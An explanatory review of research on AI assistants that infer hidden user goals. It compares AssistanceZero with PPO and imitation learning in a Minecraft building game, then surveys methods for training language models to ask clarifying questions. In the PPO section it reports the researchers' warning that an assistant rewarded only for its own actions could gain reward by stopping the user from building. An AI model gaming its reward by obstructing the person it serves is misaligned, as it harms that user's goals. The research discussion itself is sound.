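where s′ is the grid after both players have acted. The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would penalise progress, but the researchers say that a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

Some kinds of help require much less inference than others. Once the user has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out while knowing almost nothing else about the house, but adding decorations requires details the user may not yet have revealed.

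Fern and colleagues proved that an assistant that always offers the action most likely to suit the user makes at most log₂ N wrong offers, where N is the number of possible goals. That limit is about 10 for 1,000 goals, but about 1,300 for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, which is more than twice the number of blocks that could fit in one of these houses. They also assumed that a wrong offer does no harm, whereas in this game someone has to remove a wrong block.

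### Why standard RL built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO runs the current policy in many copies of the game and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. It is model-free, meaning it doesn't learn to predict what will happen next and use those predictions to plan. The user was a fixed program trained to imitate recordings of people building.

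PPO built well when it worked alone and could see the blueprint, completing 79% of a house within three minutes, compared with 25% for people. But it was almost useless as an assistant when the blueprint was hidden. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with new houses. From the third row onwards, each change is added to the previous ones.

| Assistant | House completed | User's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
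|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for choosing the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

The last row shows the best of 21 combinations of settings. The worst scored −14.4%, which means the assistant undid more of the house than it built.

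Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. An assistant that is 60% sure a block is correct earns 0.2 on average by placing it, but any single attempt earns either +1 or −1. It takes about 100 attempts to distinguish that average from zero with reasonable confidence, even if nothing else affects the score. In this game, the shared reward also includes everything the user builds or gets wrong, and each action affects many later steps.

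Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so the clearest pattern in its reward is that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It learns to do little or nothing. If it places no blocks, it never finds out which placements would have helped. An assistant that can ask questions can get stuck in a similar way if it stops asking before it has learned to use the answers.

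Rewarding only the assistant's own actions removes the noise from the user's actions, but it also changes the assistant's objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the user from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

PPO can train an assistant to help when the problem is small. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) used PPO to train assistants with memory for users who were still learning which option was best. The assistants improved results for most kinds of user when training accounted for the user's learning. Assistants trained as if the user already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes could do more harm than good.

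### AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO was failing because it had to learn both what the user wants and what to do about it from the same noisy reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal directly and then uses that prediction to plan. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves.

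AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on what the user does and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero fills both gaps with predictions. A single network with memory reads the history h and has four outputs, called heads:

- the policy head gives a probability π(a | h) for each assistant action;
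- the value head estimates the total future reward, V(h);
- the goal head estimates p(θ | h), the belief about the goal;
- the user head estimates p(aᵁ | h), the probability of each user action.

The goal head gives the probability of each of the ten block types at each of the 1,100 locations, which takes 11,000 numbers rather than a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities don't show which blocks go together, such as that a wall is probably all one colour. The search doesn't need that information because the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block, so the expected reward for a block depends only on the probabilities at its location. When the user places a new block, the network reads the longer history and can revise its predictions for the whole wall.

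### How the search works

Before each action in training, AssistanceZero runs 100 short simulations from the current history. Each one goes as follows.

1. Choose the assistant action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q(h, a) is the average result of a in earlier simulations, N(h, a) is how often they chose it, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second part favours actions that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
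2. Draw a user action at random from the user head's probabilities.
3. Apply both actions to the grid, add them to the history, and calculate the expected reward under the belief.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited before. Use the value head to estimate the reward from there on, and update the averages for every action along the path.

The expected reward in step 3 is

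R̂ = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, aᵁ, aᴬ; θ)

where h′ is the history after both actions. Laidlaw and colleagues found a less noisy version for games like this one, where each player's actions earn separate rewards. It scores the user's block with the belief after the user has acted, and the assistant's block with the belief from before. The assistant's own block, unlike the user's, is not evidence about the blueprint, so the program can calculate its expected reward without waiting for a randomly drawn user action.

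In the wall example, placing red immediately has an expected reward of 0.2 in simulation. In simulations that wait, the search samples whether the user picks up red or blue, runs the goal head again, and places the colour it now rates more likely. These simulations average 0.6, so the search can show that waiting is worthwhile. Q_MDP would assume this even if the user were never going to reveal anything.

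After the simulations, the assistant picks an action at random, giving more weight to those the search chose more often. In this game the search first chooses a type of action, such as placing a block, and then a location and block type, because 100 simulations can't cover 20,000 actions.

### How the network learns

AssistanceZero plays in 256 copies of the game at once, stores what happened, and updates the network to reduce the average of this loss over all steps:

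λ₁ · KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ · (V − G)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | h) + λ₄ · KL(p ‖ p_old) − λ₅ · log p(aᵁ | h)

The first term trains the policy head to choose each action as often as the search did. The second trains the value head to predict G, the discounted reward that followed. The third trains the goal head to give high probability to the true blueprint, which is available during training but hidden from the assistant.

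The fourth term compares the goal head's current prediction, p, with p_old, its prediction when the program first recorded that moment. Laidlaw and colleagues added this term because the goal head tended to overfit to the most recent houses. The fifth term trains the user head on what the user did next. The weights λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and λ₅ are 1, 0.01, 3 and 1, and λ₄ rises from 0 to 30 during training.

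Most of this training is supervised, but it avoids the problems that hidden goals cause for imitation. The policy head copies the search, which uses only the history, so there is no imitation gap. The goal head does learn an average over everyone with the same history, as a behaviour-cloned policy does. Averaging is a bad way to choose a colour, but it is right for the goal head because its output is a belief about the user's goal.

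Training on the assistant's own games also guards against self-delusion, because the goal head can learn that a red block the assistant placed as a guess is not evidence that the user wants red.

### What AssistanceZero achieved

AssistanceZero, paired with the same simulated user as PPO, built 27% of the house. The user needed 158 place and break actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 79.8% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the user alone.

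The search could have given AssistanceZero an unfair advantage, since it adds computation before every action. To check this, Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and used only the policy head to choose actions. The assistant still built 27.3% of the house and the user still needed 158 actions, so the network had learned what the search found during training.

They also retrained the assistant without some of its parts. These results have wider margins of error, about ±5 percentage points for the share built by the assistant.

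| Version of AssistanceZero | House completed | User's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% |
| Without memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% |
| Without the penalty for changing old beliefs | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% |

Removing memory eliminated the benefit. The theory predicts some loss, because the best action depends on the whole history, but the size of the loss is surprising, since the grid the network sees already marks which player last changed each location. PPO had done slightly better without memory, perhaps because it never learned to infer the goal. The evidence for the belief penalty is weaker, because the margins of the two results overlap.

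The explanation for PPO's failure is plausible but unproven. Laidlaw and colleagues also gave PPO a goal-prediction loss like AssistanceZero's, but its best version built 2.8% of the house with this loss, compared with 7.2% without it. Learning to predict the goal was evidently not enough when PPO didn't use the prediction to plan. But no experiment kept the search and removed only the goal head, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

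AssistanceZero also had more training than PPO. According to the published settings, it learned from about 8.2 million steps of play, compared with PPO's 4.9 million, and ran 100 simulations per step. The difference in steps alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 27%, but the simulations may have contributed, since the test without search shows only that AssistanceZero doesn't need extra computation after training. All these figures also come from games with the simulated user that the assistants trained with, and another user might behave differently.

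The players in this game can't send messages, so the assistant never learns to ask a question. It can only watch, wait, or build something and see whether the user corrects it. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to chat by treating messages as actions. Each hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, particularly when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages, but they have not tested this.

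## Which assistant helped more when both were tried on the same building task?

Laidlaw and colleagues ran simulated Minecraft games in which an assistant trained with AssistanceZero built 26% of the user's house, while two assistants trained by imitation built less than 3% each. They also ran a test with real people, who rated the AssistanceZero assistant well above one of the imitators but below a human expert. The results are strong evidence that AssistanceZero produced the best of these assistants, but much weaker evidence about imitation in general, because the more promising imitator had only nine games of helping to learn from.

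### Three assistants from 18 recorded games

All three assistants depend on the same recordings. Five people played 18 games in total, building houses from a blueprint shown as a transparent overlay. They built alone in nine games, and in the other nine an experienced Minecraft player helped them without seeing the blueprint. The two players could watch each other build but had no other way to communicate.

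The pretrained assistant is analogous to a code completion tool. Laidlaw and colleagues cloned the users' behaviour from all 18 games to create a simulated user that could build from a blueprint. This simulated user played 10,000 games with houses from the training set. The researchers deleted the blueprints from the records and trained a network with memory to predict the simulated user's next action. As an assistant, the network acts by sampling from its predictions at temperature 0.3.

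The SFT assistant starts from the pretrained network and learns to copy the expert in the nine games with a helper. The expert couldn't see the blueprint either, so there is no imitation gap.

The AssistanceZero assistant never copies the expert. It practises with a simulated user that combines the cloned behaviour with a search for useful moves.

### Results with a simulated user

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the same simulated user that AssistanceZero had trained with, on houses that were not in the training set.

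| Assistant | House completed | User's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The user in this test can finish 90% of a house alone, compared with 71% for the user in the PPO comparison, so the figures from the two tests are not directly comparable. Because this user can build most of the house without help, a good assistant mainly reduces the user's work. AssistanceZero saved the user 66 actions, or 27%. The imitation-learning assistants saved an average of four or five actions, with a margin of error of about four either way, so they may have saved none.

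AssistanceZero's results have wider margins of error, at 11 actions and 3.3 percentage points of the house, but the gaps between it and the imitators are several times larger than that. The two imitators differ by less than the margins of error, so copying the expert's nine games made the pretrained assistant little or no better.

AssistanceZero ran 20 search simulations before each action in these tests, about as many as a gaming graphics card could complete in real time. The extra computation probably doesn't explain its lead, because turning the search off made no difference in the earlier test.

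### Results with 16 people

In the human study, each of the 16 participants received a different house and built it five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in an order that varied between participants. Neither the assistants nor the expert had seen the houses before or could see the blueprint. The study did not include the pretrained assistant.

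Each participant built the same house in every condition, so differences in skill and house size did not affect the comparison. Because people improve with practice, the researchers used a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. They did not tell participants which assistant they were playing with, or whether the assistants differed.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of the SFT assistant at 1.7 ± 0.3 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 ± 0.4 and the human expert at 4.0 ± 0.5 (90% margins). AssistanceZero's average rating was about 60% of the way from the SFT assistant's to the expert's. The paper's main text calls the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert "sizeable", which fits the ratings better than the description in one figure caption, "nearly as helpful".

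Laidlaw and colleagues also counted the blocks each person placed or broke, and divided this by the same person's count when building alone. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without an assistant (p < 0.05 in a one-sided t-test). The count includes blocks that people broke to undo the assistant's mistakes, so it measures the work the assistant saved minus the work it created. It does not measure the time or attention people spent watching the assistant.

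AssistanceZero's assistant impressed participants with how it responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break several more of the same kind. To do this, an assistant has to treat the user's action as evidence about parts of the house the user has not touched. Participants said the SFT assistant was not helpful at all.

A video on the project page of Laidlaw and colleagues shows another useful behaviour. A participant starts a roof and then moves to another part of the house, while the assistant carries on with the roof.

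The user's goal was unusually stable in this study because participants had a finished blueprint to look at and had already built the house at least once. Someone designing a house as they go might break a block because they have changed their mind, and an assistant that then removed every similar block could be a nuisance.

### How much the nine games explain

Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero for 8.2 million steps. A game lasts at most 1,500 steps, so this is equivalent to at least 5,400 games of practice at helping, while the SFT assistant had nine games to copy.

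Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning does not show that nine games are enough. With a million candidate policies, it limits the copy's loss only to nearly 16 times the range of the total reward, which does not rule out a completely useless copy. The researchers expanded the data by randomly swapping block types, so that a stone wall in a recording could become a wooden one. This can teach the assistant that the same shapes occur in different materials, but it adds no new decisions by the expert.

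A poor demonstrator is a less likely explanation. The expert in the human study was rated 4.0 without seeing the blueprint, so a person with the assistant's information can help well. If the helper in the training games was about as good, an assistant that copied that helper accurately would have done better than AssistanceZero.

The pretrained assistant had 10,000 games to learn from, so its failure needs a different explanation. Those games show a user building alone, and more of them would still include no examples of helping. The result therefore supports the argument that predicting the user is a poor substitute for helping. The evidence is weaker, though, because all the games came from one program fitted to 18 recordings, which completes only 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. A network trained on thousands of real builders might make more useful predictions.

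### Other differences between the assistants

Unlike the imitation-trained assistants, AssistanceZero also learned from the true blueprints. The researchers removed the blueprints from the pretrained assistant's data, and the SFT assistant used the expert's recordings only to learn which action to take. Part of AssistanceZero's advantage could therefore come from training to predict known goals, which could also be added to imitation learning.

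The objection that the SFT assistant was poorly tuned is less convincing. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 540 combinations of settings in 100 games each, retested the best 20 in 1,000 games each, and chose the one whose assistant built the largest share of the house. The chosen version kept most of the pretrained network but reset the layers that choose actions, as one would expect if predicting a user's actions is poor preparation for choosing a helper's. It also trained for 100 passes through the data, the longest option in the search, so longer training might have improved it a little.

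However, the researchers chose the SFT assistant's settings using the simpler cloned user, then tested it with the more capable one. AssistanceZero had trained with that more capable user, which could partly explain why it won.

Another of their experiments helps check this. They trained an AssistanceZero assistant with the simpler user and tested it with the more capable one. The more capable user needed 204 actions with this assistant, 250 alone, and 183 with an assistant trained for that user. So training with the same user saved about 21 more actions, but AssistanceZero still saved 46 without it, roughly ten times as many as the SFT assistant. These figures come from only 100 games per pairing, which is why the figure for the user alone differs slightly from the 245 in the main comparison.

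### What the comparison leaves out

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not test an assistant trained with RLHF. They explain that in RLHF, people usually compare responses that differ only in the assistant's last message. In Minecraft, this would mean comparing single actions. More than half of these are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They also say that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

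Single actions are hard to judge, but people could compare longer stretches of play. They might recognise an assistant that removes the right blocks after a correction even if they couldn't rate each step. Until someone tries this, we know only that AssistanceZero beat the imitation stage of a chatbot's training, not that it would beat the whole process.

Nor does the result show that any kind of reward training would have won, since PPO also learned from reward and barely helped.

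Laidlaw and colleagues had 18 recorded games, a set of houses and a fast simulator. Using the recordings to build a simulated user for the assistant to practise with produced a much better assistant than copying the helper in nine of the games. The same approach would suit a developer with similar resources, provided that a program can score the user's goals and imitate the user reasonably well.

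### How to separate the method from the data

A fairer experiment would let both methods learn from many games of helping. Recording a human expert in thousands of games would be expensive, but the trained AssistanceZero assistant could take the expert's place. Researchers could record it helping in 9, 90, 900 and 9,000 games, then train a new network on each set by behaviour cloning. AssistanceZero cannot see the blueprint either, so imitation should work if the recordings cover enough situations.

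If the share of the house built by the copy rose from about 3% towards 26% as the number of games grew, a shortage of recordings would be the best explanation for the SFT assistant's failure. If the share stayed low, the researchers could try DAgger, in which the demonstrator chooses the right action in situations the copy has reached itself. If DAgger worked but cloning didn't, that would suggest the copy's own mistakes were leading it into situations missing from the recordings. The researchers could also train a version to predict the blueprint as well as the demonstrator's actions, to show how much the true goals contribute without any reward.

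AssistanceZero's training already includes something close to the DAgger version, because its policy head learns to copy the search in situations the assistant reached itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off, the policy head helped as much as the full system, so a network can learn to help well by copying a good helper, given enough examples. But the policy head shares most of its layers with the goal head, so we can't tell whether copying alone would have been enough.

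That result doesn't show that a developer could do without reward, because the search became a good helper by using it. Testing imitation without reward requires more recordings of people. Training the SFT assistant on even 18, 36 and 72 games with a human expert would show whether it improves quickly with more data or has stopped improving. The limit of imitation could be higher than AssistanceZero's level, given that participants preferred the human expert.

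### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this experiment or a direct replication of the original comparison. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac returned to block building in July 2026, but they compared two ways for a robot to interpret a person's moves, not imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

*MindZero* is the closest later test with real users. Like AssistanceZero, it separates working out the goal from deciding how to help, but it needs no true goals for training. A language model watches the user and proposes several goals θᵢ with probabilities qᵢ. It then receives the reward

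R = Σᵢ qᵢ · [ log P(user's actions | θᵢ) + log P(θᵢ) ] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The first part of the reward is high when the proposed goals explain what the user did and are plausible to begin with. The second part is the entropy of the probabilities, which discourages the model from settling on one goal too early. For a given set of proposals, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. A separate planner, taken from Puig and colleagues' work on household tasks, uses the proposals to choose the assistant's actions.

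Twelve people did four household tasks in a simulated home, alone and with each of three assistants. An assistant using a small untrained model made them 2.6% faster than working alone, and the same model trained with *MindZero* made them 19.7% faster. Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model with no special training for the task, made them 23.4% faster. The last two figures have standard errors of more than six percentage points, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

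Reward training clearly improved the small model, but the study doesn't show whether imitation would have done as well, because no baseline learned from examples of good goal inference. The closest comparison was unplanned. Llama-3.2-3B could not write its proposals in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on proposals from a larger untrained model. After reward training, it sped up a simulated user by only 4.3%, compared with 17.4% and 19.1% for two models trained without this step. The researchers suspect that it learned the poor quality of the examples along with their format, but it was also the smallest of the three models, which could instead explain the weaker result.

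## Do language models learn to ask about unclear requests from examples or from reward?

After fine-tuning on about 1,300 example dialogues with clarifying questions, a language model asked about none of the ambiguous requests in a test. After reinforcement learning, the same model asked about 87.3% of them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report this result for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* and call their training method CIGAsk. Much of the change came from a bonus specifically for asking about requests that the dataset labels as ambiguous, so the result is weaker evidence for reward than it first appears.

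The requests are questions about financial tables. In one request, the user wants an operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce later taxes), and the table has different figures for 2018 and 2019. A second model, GPT-4o, plays the user. It has the year the user means but reveals it only if the assistant asks about the year, and it answers vague questions by asking the assistant to be more specific. The final answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well its words match the correct answer.

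| Qwen2.5-7B | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Untrained, told to ask first every time | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Untrained, free to ask or answer | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| After SFT and RL | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When it could choose whether to ask, the untrained model asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones. Its questions were also poor. In the carryforward example, a prompted model asked for "more context", got the same request back and gave a wrong figure. The RL-trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

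### How CIGAsk rewards a question

The RL algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. The model holds five practice conversations about each request, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward for a conversation adds up the answer score, a term for each question and a bonus:

reward = answer score + 0.3 · Σ IG + bonus

IG stands for information gain, and it measures how much the user's reply helped:

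IG = log P(y\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y\* | conversation without the reply)

Here y\* is the correct answer, and P is its probability under a frozen copy of the model. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6, IG is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward for the question is about 0.33. If the reply only repeats the original request, the reward is roughly zero. STaR-GATE scored whole conversations in a similar way, but CIGAsk assigns this reward to the individual question.

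The copy of the model that scores the questions has to stay frozen because the score would otherwise shift as the model changes. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.607.

The bonus depends on the label for the request.

| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
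| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

If a model assigns probability p to a request being ambiguous, its expected bonus is 0.3(2p − 1) for asking and −0.3p for answering at once. The bonus alone therefore favours asking whenever p is above 1/3. The information-gain term can add up to 0.6 for each question, so it's not surprising that the model also asked about a quarter of the clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three in five of the model's questions were about clear requests.

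### Which part of the reward did the work

Li and colleagues retrained the model without each part of the reward.

| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the model asked about just 8.7% of ambiguous requests. Questions didn't lower the reward, so a policy that asked about every ambiguous request and used the replies would have scored higher, but the model didn't learn it. The likely reason is the problem in the wall example, where asking doesn't help until the assistant has learned to use the answer. Training also can't reinforce questions the model never asks. If a model asks in 1% of its practice conversations,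 a group of five contains a question only about 5% of the time, and in the other groups GRPO can't compare asking with not asking.

The bonus avoids this problem by rewarding the model for asking a question, whatever happens afterwards. But it doesn't teach the model to ask well. A 3-billion-parameter version trained without the information-gain term asked about as often as one trained with it, but the score for its answers after a question fell to nearly zero.

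RL also improved the answers of models that rarely asked questions. Rewarding only the final answer raised the answer score from 0.581 to 0.683, nearly half of the total gain to 0.795. So the total gain comes partly from better reading of tables and only partly from asking.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the answer scores look noisy. A bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.3 gave a score of 0.702, lower than the 0.736 without a bonus. Noise of this size is much too small to explain the change in how often the model asks, and the change held up when Li and colleagues used the same method on other models. Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr-7B, the rates were 71.2% and 4.4%.

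### Why the fine-tuned model never asked

Li and colleagues don't explain why their fine-tuned model asked no clarifying questions (0%) even though it was trained to copy dialogues full of them. Their RL results show that the model must have occasionally asked them in its practice conversations, because RL can only reinforce actions that the model tries.

One likely explanation is the way the test chose the model's actions. The paper describes its evaluations as greedy, meaning the model always takes its most likely next step. A model that would otherwise ask 40% of the time and answer 60% of the time would then never ask. The description isn't fully clear, because it also mentions a temperature of 1 for whole conversations, which would allow less likely actions.

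The fine-tuning was also brief, at 84 steps compared with up to 300 steps of RL. With 32 requests per step and five conversations per request, the RL stage could include as many as 48,000 practice conversations. The bonus also gave the model feedback each time on whether it should have asked. A fairer comparison would give SFT the same labels, for example by training on thousands of requests where the demonstrated helper asks a question when the request is labeled "ambiguous" and answers when it is labeled "clear". This set of examples failed to teach the model to ask, but without that experiment we don't know whether examples in general would fail.

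### What other systems reward

Standard RLHF scores a clarifying question before the user has answered it. *CollabLLM* (2025) instead simulates several possible continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply, scores each whole conversation against the user's goal, and uses the average score as the reply's reward. For example, if the assistant asks whether to paint a wall red or blue, the question gets credit when the wall ends up the right color.

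In a long conversation, it can be hard to tell which messages contributed to the result. *SWEET-RL* (Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate network to evaluate each of the assistant's turns during training. This network is given the correct result, which is available only during training and is never shown to the assistant. In the paper's tests, which involved creating something with a simulated user, standard RL methods for multi-turn conversations often generalised poorly to new tasks.

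*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards an assistant directly for asking clarifying questions. The assistant makes bookings, such as hotels and restaurants, for a simulated user. It gets a point for using the right format, which includes a marked-up clarifying question, and further reward when another language model judges the question to be relevant, specific and clear. The reward doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeds. This is close to rewarding the model for asking every time, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise needless questions. In their test, however, the average conversation fell from 8.1 to 5.8 turns, probably because the practice requests were ambiguous by design and a good question prevented several failed attempts.

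A question can also be informative without being useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an assistant choosing between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but can't help with the choice. Asking about a deadline for arrival can. CLEAT therefore rewards the difference that a question makes. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the program runs some continuations in which the assistant asks a particular question and others in which it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is

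g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q(h, z) is the average result after asking about z, and V(h) is the average result of carrying on. If the assistant would have succeeded anyway, the question gets no credit. The value also changes as training proceeds, since an assistant that gets better at using answers gains more from asking, while one that gets better at managing alone gains less. A small separate network learns to predict g and decides which questions to test next. After training, it also decides when to ask.

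Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price of a question into the reward:

reward = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (number of words in the answer)

The prompt includes the values of α and β, so one model can learn to ask freely when the penalty for questions is low and to guess when it is high. It can also answer several interpretations at once, which takes more words but saves the user a turn.

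The method repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its best conversations, as in STaR-GATE, but selects them differently. In the wall example, a lucky guess earns the highest reward, 1, while asking first earns 0.9, so keeping only the top conversations would teach the assistant to guess. Berant and colleagues avoid this by grouping conversations by the type of action the assistant took and averaging the reward over the possible meanings of the request. Guessing red then averages 0.2, while asking averages 0.9.

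On a set of ambiguous trivia questions, the trained 9-billion-parameter model asked for clarification 54.8% of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 42.7% when the penalty, α, was 2, and 18.3% when it was 20, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Larger models without this training didn't respond as well to the stated penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty increased, with its rate rising from 23.6% to 49.6%. Gemini 3 Flash did better, with its rate falling from 33.9% to 22.4%.

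### The same model with examples and with reward

Two of these studies also trained the same base model on examples, and their results differ. In the booking task, Acikgoz and colleagues found that SFT raised the share of successful conversations only from 25.6% to 28.8%, while RL raised it to 46.2%. They say the SFT model copied the structure of the dialogues without learning when or why to ask.

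But direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses and never lets the model try anything itself, did nearly as well as RL. In each pair, both conversations had the same goal, but one included a clarifying question and succeeded, while the other had no question and failed. The DPO model succeeded in 45.7% of conversations, which is indistinguishable from RL given the margins of error. SFT may therefore have fallen short more because it had no examples of failure than because it couldn't experiment. All these models were tested on the collection of dialogues that supplied the starting material for their training, so the results provide little evidence about new kinds of task.

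Huang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the final result, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GRPO as the reinforcement learning method. They averaged each result over three training runs.

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL on the final result | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether an instruction needs a question | 65.7% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
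| Answering requests with missing information | 38.7% | 43.9% | 39.7% | 48.4% |
| An environment left out of training (Telepathy) | 49.1% | 39.0% | 54.9% | 57.7% |

SFT was ahead on the first three tests. The second most directly measures whether a model knows when to ask, since it has to ask if an instruction is incomplete and proceed if it is complete. On that test, SFT improved the untrained model's performance by about 12 points, while RL on the final result barely changed it. SFT made the model worse on Telepathy, while RL made it better. Across all ten tests in the paper, SFT and RL on the final result each had the higher average on five, often by less than the variation between runs.

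This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that reward for the final answer did little to make their model ask. The best results in both studies came from rewards that gave more information about the question. Huang and colleagues gave CLEAT and plain RL the same number of practice continuations per decision, so extra practice doesn't explain CLEAT's advantage. The advantage also doesn't depend only on the separate network that chooses questions, since the trained model still scored 59.5% on travel planning without it.

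A model can learn to ask about unclear requests from either examples or reward, but either method can fail. The examples have to show when asking is wrong as well as when it is right. The reward has to be based on the question's own effect on the result, separate from everything else that affected it.

### Computing the value of a question

An assistant can also decide whether to ask without any training for it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have it work out, each time, what an answer would be worth. Their method, REVOIR, starts from the candidate goals and weights that a language model proposes for the user. The language model also suggests several questions and simulates how a user with each of the goals would answer them. For each simulated answer, the program updates the weights and estimates how good the assistant's next response would be. The value of asking is

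V_ask = E[ V_act(b′) ] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

where b′ is the belief after the user's answer, and the average is over the answers the user might give. V_act(b′) is the reward the assistant expects if it acts on that belief. The assistant asks if V_ask is higher than V_act(b), the value of acting on what it believes now. This is the same comparison as in the wall example.

The improvement in expected reward from an answer, before subtracting any costs, is called the value of information. It can't be negative for an assistant that always chooses the best of a fixed set of actions:

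E[ maxₐ G(b′, a) ] ≥ maxₐ G(b, a)

Here G(b, a) is the expected reward of action a under belief b. On average, the belief after the answer equals the belief before it, so an assistant that ignored the answer would do as well as before. One that uses the answer correctly will do at least as well. Real models sometimes misuse answers, so asking can make their results worse even when there is no penalty for asking. CLEAT therefore measures a question's value for the model being trained.

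REVOIR also takes into account that the user may correct a mistake. Suppose the user in the wall example can have a wrong block replaced, and the only loss is the 0.1 burden of saying so. Placing red at once then gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. This is better than the 0.9 from asking, because the user has to answer a question every time but make a correction only when the guess is wrong. Asking is better if the burden of a correction is more than 0.25.

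Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model. With its most generous word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it needed a total of 3.9 questions and corrections. The other methods ended up with more questions and corrections. One baseline, which kept asking until it was confident enough of the user's meaning, went from 3.9 questions to a total of 11.9 questions and corrections, because its rule couldn't account for the possibility that a correction might take less effort.

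The main result comes from a household simulation in which the assistant cooks meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of these preferences for users whose preferences it had seen as examples in its prompt, and 56.0% for new users. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR still satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asks, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

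The comparison is fair in some respects. REVOIR and the fine-tuned policy used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the fine-tuned policy's results from an earlier paper, and the policy's training hadn't included a penalty for asking questions. With one, it could probably have learned to ask fewer. REVOIR was also given the scoring rule (the share of preferences met) and only had to infer the preferences.

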